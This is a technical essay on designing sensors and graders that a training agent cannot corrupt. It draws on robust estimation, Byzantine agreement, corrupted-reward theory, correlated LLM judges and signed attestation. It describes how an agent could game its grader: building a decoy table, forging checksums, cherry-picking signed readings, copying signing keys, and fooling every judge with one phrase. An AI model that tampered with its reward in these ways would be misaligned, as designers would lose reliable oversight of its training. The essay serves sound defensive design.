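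The equations above also assume that the commands $u$ are known, but in training the agent gives the commands, and its account of them may be incomplete. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) covers attackers who falsify up to $r$ commands as well as $s$ sensors. The state can then be recovered if and only if, after any $2s$ sensors are removed, the rest still determine it even when any $2r$ of the commands are unknown. Corrupted sensors still have to be fewer than half, but some systems can tolerate the corruption of every command. For a grader, this favours sensors that reveal the final state directly over reconstructing it from the agent's reported actions.

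### What noise changes

Without noise, two uncorrupted sensors that measure the same thing agree exactly, so any difference exposes an attack. Real sensors usually differ a little even without an attack. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with three noisy sensors that measure one changing value, where the attacker may control any one sensor. Their method searches for two sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, fit the estimate computed from those two alone. In general, with $p$ sensors and at most $k$ corrupted, it searches for $p-k$ sensors whose readings fit the estimate computed from those sensors alone.

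The $2k$ condition still applies, but the guarantee is weaker. After enough readings, the designer gets an estimate that has a bounded average error with high probability. No method can guarantee less error than the least informative set of $p-k$ untouched sensors would give, because the attacker can make the most informative $k$ sensors report only zeros. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them corrupted, only the untouched group passed the test out of ten possible groups of three. The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 3,003 for fifteen sensors with five corrupted, although a more selective search took about a tenth of the time in that case.

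An attacker can also hide small changes in the noise. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) calculates how much damage this can do when the noise has a known maximum. Suppose noise can put each of the five record counters off by up to 10. The designer estimates the count by averaging the readings and raises an alarm if any sensor differs from the average by more than $\sqrt{5}\times 10$, or about 22 records. Noise alone can't trigger this alarm. If there is no alarm and at least one sensor is untouched, that sensor is within 10 of the true count and within about 22 of the average, so the average is off by at most about 32, even if the other four sensors are corrupted.

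An error of 32 records may be harmless in a control system that keeps correcting itself. It matters more when a score depends on every record arriving, because an agent could lose 32 records in each episode and still get full reward. Mishra and colleagues' statistical guarantee also requires many readings of the same system, but an episode may produce only one row count. Designers therefore have good reason to use sensors with exact readings, such as checksums, where they can.

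Some training methods treat an unreliable grader purely as a source of noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for a model that judges from images whether an agent has completed its task. If the judge wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of failures and wrongly fails a share $\beta$ of successes, a standard correction replaces its verdict $m$, which is 1 or 0, with

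$$\tilde m = \frac{m-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so successes average 1 and failures average 0. The correction works as long as the error rates stay the same. If the agent finds an image that fools the judge every time, it gets a reward of 1.29 per episode without doing the task, which is more than the average of 1 for real successes.

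### The Byzantine generals and the trusted collector

Computer scientists often quote a stricter requirement, that fewer than a third of the participants be corrupt. It comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

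With three generals, one of them a traitor, there is no way to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to obey the order he received, in case the commander is loyal. If the commander did order the second lieutenant to retreat, he has to obey for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

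Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger armies. If $3m$ generals could cope with $m$ traitors, three generals could each play the parts of $m$ of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. So coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals. With four generals and one traitor, each loyal lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has.

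Unforgeable signatures relax the requirement. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and see that he is the traitor. They all end up with the same set of signed orders and apply the same rule to it. This works for any number of traitors. A signature prevents someone from misreporting another participant's message, but a corrupted sensor can still sign a false reading of its own.

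If a single trusted grader receives every reading directly, there are no other recipients who could hold a conflicting set. The grader only has to outvote the false readings, so $2m+1$ sensors are enough to correct $m$ false readings, provided each sensor can reveal the outcome on its own. Tolerating two corrupted sensors therefore takes five sensors and a trusted grader, compared with seven participants when nobody is trusted and there are no signatures.

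A training pipeline with one grader in a separate environment resembles the case with a trusted collector. The comparison holds only if the channels meet the conditions Lamport and colleagues set for their messengers: messages arrive unchanged, the recipient knows who sent each one, and missing messages can be detected. If an agent that controls one sensor can send readings in the name of two others, the grader will count one corrupted sensor as three votes. A pipeline is closer to the generals' problem when several graders on different machines collect readings separately and then have to agree on a score, especially if some of those machines may be compromised.

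Graders can agree on a score that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that their solution only ensures that all working processors use the same input, even if a faulty device supplied a meaningless one. They recommend several input devices for important data. A missile defence system, for example, needs more than one radar as well as more than one computer.

### Rewards from a corrupted channel

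The results so far concern a grader trying to find out what happened. A learning agent has a related problem, because it can't tell from its rewards alone whether they reflect what the designer wants. Two years before their work on reward tampering, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described this mathematically. Each state $s$ of the environment has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent sees only

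$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. It leaves the reward unchanged in a normal state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ turns every reward into 1.

No agent can solve this problem in general if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and misses in one environment whatever true reward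 it gains in the other. The robot, for example, can't learn from experience whether the shower is corrupted and baking cakes is valuable, or the reverse.

A limit on corruption doesn't help much if the agent can learn about each state only while in it. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with only two corrupted states in which even an agent that reasons about possible corruption loses almost all the reward it could have had. If a corrupted state reports a high reward for itself, the agent gets no evidence from other states to contradict it. They propose *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, a person in the kitchen can tell a robot how much reward showering should get.

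Now assume that some states are safe, meaning that observations made there are always true, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can move between all states can learn the true reward function if, for every state, at least one of two things holds:

- the agent can observe that state's reward from a safe state, or
- it can observe that state's reward from more than $2q$ states.

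In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote, since at most $q$ observations can be false. This is the same $2q+1$ limit, with the places the agent observes from acting as the sensors. The two conditions correspond to isolation and redundancy. A separate grading environment that can measure the outcome itself is a safe place to observe from, so one measurement is enough. Without such an environment, the designer needs more than twice as many sensors as the agent might corrupt.

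Everitt and colleagues use a small example to show what decoupling adds. It has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. A dash means the agent receives no information.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

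With decoupled feedback, the agent observes the same pair of rewards from both states. Any other pair could be correct only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out. With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0), because either observation might be the false one.

The theorem requires more than $2q = 2$ places to observe from, and the example has only two. It still works because the two observations happen to agree, and $q+1$ matching observations must include a true one. If state 2 had reported (0, 0) instead, the agent would know that one of the two was corrupt but not which, and it would need a third observation to decide. Likewise, a grader can trust unanimous readings from $s+1$ sensors but needs $2s+1$ to settle every disagreement.

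*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the impossibility result into a game with two buttons. One button gives a point, and after four rounds the reported results may reverse. If they do, either the buttons have swapped or the source of the reports has started to state the opposite of every result. A verified record of one round shows which happened, but only because the rules say that a source that starts giving false reports does so in every later round. Without that rule, the record would show only whether the report for that round was true.

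Khah gave the game to three language models, with the verified record included. They recognised a false source in at least 93% of cases on average, but a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen also accused an accurate source 38% of the time when nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and all three are now old, so newer ones may do much better. Still, a designer gains nothing by using a model to compare two numbers, because a line of code can do it.

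### Justifying the cap

Every bound in this section assumes a cap on how many sensors the agent can corrupt. Shoukry and Tabuada call this cap $s$, Lamport and colleagues call it $m$, and Everitt and colleagues call it $q$. The cap can't be inferred from the readings, because the grader could see five matching counts whether none or all five of the sensors were corrupted.

A designer therefore has to justify the cap by what the agent can reach, starting with the list of read and write access from the previous section. One way is to consider how many commands tampering takes. If the designer is confident that an agent will use no more than 100 commands on tampering during an episode, then by the earlier figures it could forge the tests and the database measurement with 50 commands, but could not forge the log. The cap is therefore two of the three sensors. A majority vote would fail, but a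 rule that all three must agree would still detect any fault that shows up in the log.

The cap also has to account for weaknesses that the sensors share. If one administrator password within the agent's reach gives access to all three sensors, the cap rises from two to three, and neither rule offers protection. Adding a fourth and a fifth sensor behind the same password would raise the cap to five.

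## Choosing sensors that do not fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, one event or weakness makes several sensors wrong at once. Someone might tamper with the sensors using an administrator password that works on all of them. A power cut, a bug in a shared library or a faulty update from a supplier can also cause this kind of failure without any tampering.

### What a small shared risk does

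Suppose an agent has a probability of 0.1 of corrupting each of three sensors during an episode. If the sensors are independent, it corrupts all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's risk comes from an administrator account that all three share. The account then contributes 0.01, and each sensor's own weaknesses contribute about 0.09, so

$$P(\text{all three}) \approx 0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.011.$$

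This probability is eleven times the probability for independent sensors, and nearly all of it comes from the account. Adding a fourth sensor behind the same account lowers it only to about 0.010, while halving the risk from the account lowers it to about 0.006 with no new sensor.

The calculation treats the agent's success as luck, which is too generous to the designer, because training reinforces any route that has worked once.

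A designer can look for shared causes by listing what each sensor depends on and marking anything that appears more than once. In the import example, the list might turn up the following:

| Shared dependency | How it could mislead several sensors |
|---|---|
| Power or network | An outage cuts off both the database and the receiving service, and both then report their last values from before it |
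| Administrator account | One login can edit the tests, the database and the log |
| Code | The tests and the checksum program strip accents with the same function, so neither detects that "José" has become "Jose" |
| Training data | Two model judges that review the repair both miss the same kind of bug |
| Supplier | One vendor's update makes the database and the receiving service count duplicate records as new ones |
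| The cue itself | The row count and the checksum both query a table called "customers", so one decoy table satisfies both |

Shared causes of failure are most dangerous when they leave several sensors reporting the same plausible but wrong value. An outage that leaves the grader with no readings is much less dangerous if the grader fails closed, because it then gives no reward.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

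On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French air accident investigators. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and its computers used them to prevent a stall.

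Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011) explain in *Hands across the sea* that a jet of water can push enough water into a sensor's casing to block the sensor once the water freezes. Two of the three sensors froze this way during the cruise. According to the BEA findings reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016), both stopped moving within about two minutes, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal values for cruising flight, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

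Near Perpignan, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protections and waited for them to intervene. The protections never did, because matching false readings from the two frozen sensors had in effect outvoted the third sensor's true reading and disabled them. A stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle, which shows that the third sensor was working.

The sensors were only one cause. The crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, while the Airbus manual specified 14,000, and nobody corrected the horizontal stabiliser, which had moved to its full nose-up position. But the sensor failure is a clear case of a shared cause defeating redundancy, because the sensors had the same design and went through the same rinse.

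The aircraft also had a more independent check. One computer estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another estimated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Once the sensors froze, the two estimates diverged and a message about the weight appeared on a cockpit display. According to Albright's extracts, the crew did not notice it. Fuel consumption doesn't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors, so this comparison could expose a fault that comparing the two frozen sensors could not. Nobody watches the thousands of episodes in a training run, so a grader would have to respond to such a discrepancy automatically.

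### Programs written separately

Software sensors can make the same mistake even if they share no code. This is a risk for a designer who wants several independent checkers for the import task and has a language model write them. The approach is an old one called N-version programming, in which separate programmers write the same program and the majority output is used. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification now that language models have made each one cheap to produce.

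*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the specification with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

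Each program was right in more than 99% of cases, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared background at one university doesn't explain the result.

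About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

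The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that using several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. An experiment can therefore reveal dependence, but finding none is weaker evidence that the versions fail independently.

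For the import task, three checksum programs written to the same specification might all mishandle the same unusual characters. It would probably be better to combine one checksum with a check that works differently, such as looking up a random sample of customers through the live application and comparing each field with the old record.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Model judges are the sensors whose dependence researchers have measured most thoroughly in recent work. The usual summary is the *effective number of votes*, which is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\varphi$, it is

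$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Correlation $\varphi$ between the errors raises this to $\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\varphi)/k$, the same variance as $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would give. So $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls from $k$ at $\varphi = 0$ to 1 at $\varphi = 1$. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches but never exceeds $1/\varphi$.

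*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the error correlation $\varphi$ between nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The average $\varphi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

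All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel.

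Kohli tried to recover the missing accuracy with better ways of combining votes, including one that weighted each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

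The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. This subset matters because many of the pairs are ambiguous, so a judge can be "wrong" merely by disagreeing with a narrow human majority. On a separate set of 1,000 comparisons between two responses, where the correct choice was fixed in advance, the panel had 1.99 effective votes. All nine models are now old, but there is some evidence that the problem is worse with better models.

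*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

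Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It especially overrates models from its own family. A designer who trains an agent with a judge from the same family therefore has to worry about errors the judge shares with the agent as well as those it shares with other judges.

Larger panels don't solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on tasks like Kohli's. Replacing judges worked better than adding more. In panels of the five or seven most accurate models, replacing at most two raised another measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The models removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated each other's errors, while their replacements ranked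 between 15th and 32nd in accuracy.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Disagreement between judges might seem to offer a warning when their scores are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it can't warn of errors that all the judges share. Leaving aside fixed differences in how generous the judges are, write judge $j$'s score for a response $a$ as

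$$r_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is the error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the error particular to judge $j$. Suppose these errors average zero over the possible responses, the judge-specific errors all have the same variance, and all the errors are independent of each other. Then for $J$ judges,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},$$

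$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. The shared error is absent from the second formula because it moves every score by the same amount.

Suppose four judges' errors have a shared component with a variance of 25 and a judge-specific component with a variance of 1. Their disagreement is only 0.75, but their average error has a variance of 25.25. Swapping the two variances raises disagreement to 18.75 and lowers the variance of the average error to 7.25, so the panel that disagrees more is more accurate.

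A designer might still hope to work out the shared error from the scores in some cleverer way. The proof that this is impossible takes two lines. Choose any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible responses, and define a different true quality and a different shared error:

$$q'(a) = q(a) + h(a), \qquad c'(a) = c(a) - h(a).$$

Then $q' + c' + u_j = q + c + u_j$, so every judge gives every response the same score in both cases. Any statistic computed from the scores is also the same, even though the true quality and the shared error differ. If three judges give a response 80, 82 and 84, its quality could be 82 with small individual errors, or 52 with a shared error of 30. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel or a further assumption about the errors.

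Shared error does more harm when a system searches for high scores. Suppose the system generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let $z_k$ be the average judge error on response $k$, and assume that large errors are no more common than in a bell curve with variance $v$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

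The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. With $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, the judges overrate the chosen response by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. The chosen response is worse than the best one available by at most twice that amount on average.

If nine judges' individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.391, then $v = 1/2.18 \approx 0.46$. The bound is about 1.5 points for 10 responses and 2.5 points for 1,000. With nine independent judges, the bound for 1,000 responses would be about 1.2 points. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation would only reduce the 1,000-response bound from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

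The bound grows slowly with $K$, but it is probably too optimistic for training. It applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors keep the same properties throughout the search, and Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover training in which this condition fails. An agent that learns a phrase that fools every judge changes the distribution of errors, because it can then produce that phrase every time.

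Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of up to five judges on school mathematics problems, having them choose the best of up to 32 answers from a small model. The five-judge panel overrated its chosen answers by about 0.11 points less than single judges did, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Its chosen answers were correct only about 3 percentage points more often. No other way of combining the scores chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The model solved only 3% of the problems, so these comparisons are imprecise.

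### Using two outside anchors

Estimating the shared error requires an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the panel. In the import example, a person could compare a sample of records by hand. But if the anchor has its own error $\eta$ and reads $q + \eta$, subtracting it from the judges' average leaves $z - \eta$, and the variance of $\eta$ cannot be distinguished from extra error shared by all the judges.

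Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab subtract each anchor separately and multiply the two results:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\eta_1)(z-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[z^2] - \mathbb{E}[z\eta_1] - \mathbb{E}[z\eta_2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_1\eta_2] = \operatorname{Var}(z).$$

The last three terms are zero because the errors are unrelated and average to zero. In simulations, the method recovered the true variance almost exactly, however noisy the anchors were. It is hard to get unrelated errors from two model judges because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work differently from each other, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

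The method also needs a lot of data. On the one real task suitable for a full trial, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. For most designers, anchors are more practical for finding particular cases where the whole panel is wrong.

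### Choosing sensors and measuring their dependence

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't rely on separate development to avoid common faults. They analyse how parts could fail together and change the design accordingly. For a training signal, this could work as follows:

1. **List the dependencies.** For each sensor, write down its power, network, accounts, code, training data, supplier and the cue it responds to. Mark everything that two or more sensors share.
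2. **Work out what each shared failure would look like.** Start with those that would produce matching, plausible readings, because a grader that fails closed already covers missing ones.
3. **Replace duplicates with sensors that use a different cue.** A second query to the same table is a poor addition to a row count. A record of what left the old system, kept under another account, is a better one, as the fuel-based estimate of weight was on the A320.
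4. **Test the sensors on cases with known outcomes.** Include correct repairs, ordinary failures and deliberately planted faults, with at least one for each shared dependency. Good sensors make few mistakes on routine cases, so planted faults supply most of the evidence.
5. **Calculate $\varphi$ and $n_{\text{eff}}$, and count the cases in which every sensor was wrong.** In Kohli's data, the estimate of $n_{\text{eff}}$ settled after about 200 items. Its value depends on the mix of test cases, so compare sets of sensors on the same mix.
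6. **Change the set and measure again.** Remove sensors that repeat each other's errors, even if they are accurate, and repeat the test on recent episodes as the agent changes.

The fifth step counts joint failures separately because a low average correlation can understate the risk that all the sensors fail together. In the example with three sensors and a shared account, the correlation between any two is only about 0.09, which gives 2.5 effective votes out of 3, but all three are eleven times as likely to fail together as independent sensors would be. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 result by Josef Chen that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. The count needs a fair number of cases, since finding no joint failures in 300 only shows that the rate is probably below 1%.

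Item difficulty can distort measurements of how often judges fail together, because even independent judges will both fail more often on hard items. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, a study of 18 models. They estimate how often each model fails at a given level of difficulty, multiply two models' failure rates to get how often both would fail by chance, and give more weight to unexpected joint failures on easy items. They also measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, adjusting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

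Both measures helped predict which models a judge would overrate, with rank correlations of about 0.5, while ordinary correlation between the models' results barely helped, at 0.06. When Kuai and colleagues used their measures to reweight three judges, accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%. This fits Kohli's finding that better aggregation adds little, and suggests that designers should measure dependence mainly to decide which sensors to install.

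## What a signature at the moment of capture proves

Independent sensors are little use if the agent can change their readings before the grader sees them. In the import example, a program beside the live database computes the checksum, and the result then crosses a network and may wait in a file. If the program signs its result immediately, the grader can detect any later change. The signature does not protect against anything that went wrong before signing.

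### From a reading to a signed reading

Signing starts with a hash, which resembles a checksum but must withstand deliberate attempts to match it. A 32-bit checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an agent that has garbled some records could keep altering an unimportant field until the checksum matched the original. SHA-256, a common hash function, has $2^{256}$ possible values, and nobody knows a feasible way to find different data with the same hash. The developer should use SHA-256 for the database checksum as well.

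A sensor and a grader can then proceed as follows:

1. Before the episode, the sensor generates a secret key $sk$, which never leaves it, and a matching public key $pk$. The manufacturer or the developer issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that $pk$ belongs to this sensor.
2. The sensor takes a reading $r$. It adds the time $t$, a counter $c$ that goes up by one with each reading, and a *challenge* $n$, a random number that the grader has just sent.
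3. It joins these values together, hashes them with the hash function $H$ and signs the hash:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(r \,\|\, t \,\|\, c \,\|\, n)\big).$$

4. The grader recomputes the hash from the values it received and uses $pk$ to check that $\sigma$ matches. It also checks the certificate, the counter and the challenge.

If the agent changes one digit of $r$, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The agent can't make a new signature without $sk$. The grader holds only $pk$, so breaking into it doesn't let anyone forge the sensor's signature.

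These steps show which key signed the reading and that the signed values haven't changed since, but not how the sensor produced $r$. An agent that replaced the checksum program would get a valid signature on whatever value the replacement returned. *Attestation* addresses this by having the device also sign a hash of the software that produced the reading. The grader then compares that hash with the hash of the approved program.

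### A genuine checksum of the wrong table

Even if the developer has done all this, and the agent can neither alter the checksum program nor read its key, the agent can still get a validly signed checksum in several ways without repairing the import service.

The model can fake the result by copying the 10,000 records across by hand, so that the program signs a correct checksum while the service stays broken.

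The agent can also set up the decoy "customers" table and have the program read that instead of the real one. The program then signs a genuine checksum of the wrong table. The developer can make this harder by including the server's identity and the table's internal number in the signed data, and by checking which table the application reads.

The agent can leave readings out. Suppose its repair delivers all the records intact only one time in ten. If it can run the import 20 times and choose which signed checksum to submit, it has a $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ chance of getting at least one that passes. Every signature is valid, and only the counter could reveal that the grader received reading 14 but not the 13 before it.

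Finally, someone may have copied the key. If the key is in a file that an administrator account can read, an agent with that account can sign any checksum, on any machine. The grader can't distinguish signatures made with the copied key from the sensor's own. It may detect a conflict if a reading signed with the copied key has the same number as one from the sensor, but only if it receives both.

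In our invented example, forging the row count and checksum took 40 commands. If those commands altered the numbers on their way to the grader, signing the numbers at capture prevents the forgery, and the agent has to use the method that takes the next fewest commands. If the commands built a decoy table instead, the forgery still works and still takes 40.

### What a signed photograph asserts

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a picture came from and how people have edited it. In the version that C2PA (2026) published in January, a camera writes statements called assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and hashes that tie the statements to the image. The camera lists these assertions in a claim, signs the claim and embeds everything in the image file.

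Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should be used to check only whether the statements signed with an image belong to it, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data are good or bad. Whether to believe the statements depends on who signed them. A statement can also come from outside the signing software, and the standard has a field for recording its source, which can be set to "entered by a human".

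The hash can leave out some of the file's metadata, such as an unverified user name, but the signing software is responsible for ensuring that nothing an attacker puts in those fields changes how people interpret the image. Similarly, if the database program signed a table's checksum but not the table's number, an agent could present the signed checksum as that of another table.

C2PA's *Security Considerations* describes attacks on cameras that resemble the agent's tampering. A photo of a television picture gets a valid signature, because the camera correctly records what came through the lens. An attacker could inject data between the lens and the processor, or steal a signing key. Anyone can also strip the signed package from a file, leaving an unsigned picture. Stripping is easier for a grader to handle than for a newspaper reader, because the expected readings are known in advance and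 the grader can give no reward when one arrives unsigned.

A second measurement at the moment of capture can help detect staged scenes. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, can check whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen, so a forger has to fake the depth as well as the picture.

### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released a firmware update that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Owners could apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera, which Nikon said would let them prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. The company confirmed a fault eight days later.

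The photographer Adam Horshack found a security vulnerability in the Nikon Z6 III's C2PA feature, which was technically in beta. The flaw involved the multiple exposure mode, which combines several images into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a camera with a certificate could include an image from a camera without one, and the combined result passed authentication checks. Horshack first demonstrated this with a photo of a screenshot. According to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he then wrote a program that encodes any digital image in Nikon's raw format and had his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

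The camera signed the output of a step that accepted images from outside, so Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography or copy a key. Nikon had thought about part of this problem, since its announcement said that images edited in the camera would carry no provenance information. But multiple exposure gave outside data another way to reach the signature. A designer should trace every input to the signing step. The checksum program has much the same weakness as the camera if it takes the table's name from a settings file that the agent can write, or if it reuses a stored result.

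Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this did not fully solve the problem. A camera removed its certificate only when it synchronised with Nikon's cloud service, so an owner who never synchronised could keep signing images. Verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so they still accepted the images, although Horshack's failed when he forced the check.

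The revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon told its users that the credentials on their images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Genuine and forged pictures carried the same kind of signature, so the company had no simple way to revoke only the forgeries. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

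### Attestation by protected processors

To attest software, a device needs a part that the software can't deceive. On servers this is usually a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives a plain account of how a distant verifier can check what runs inside. The processor typically keeps a running hash of the code and data it loads, which one can write as

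$$M_i = H\big(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(\text{component}_i)\big).$$

Changing any of the components, or their order, changes the final value. The processor signs that value with an attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects this key to a root key held by the manufacturer. The verifier checks the chain and compares the final value with a list of approved values.

The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer certified only keys inside genuine chips and kept its root key secret, and that the isolation works as described. It also has to trust that the list of approved values is current, because an old version of the checksum program with a known flaw will still match an old list.

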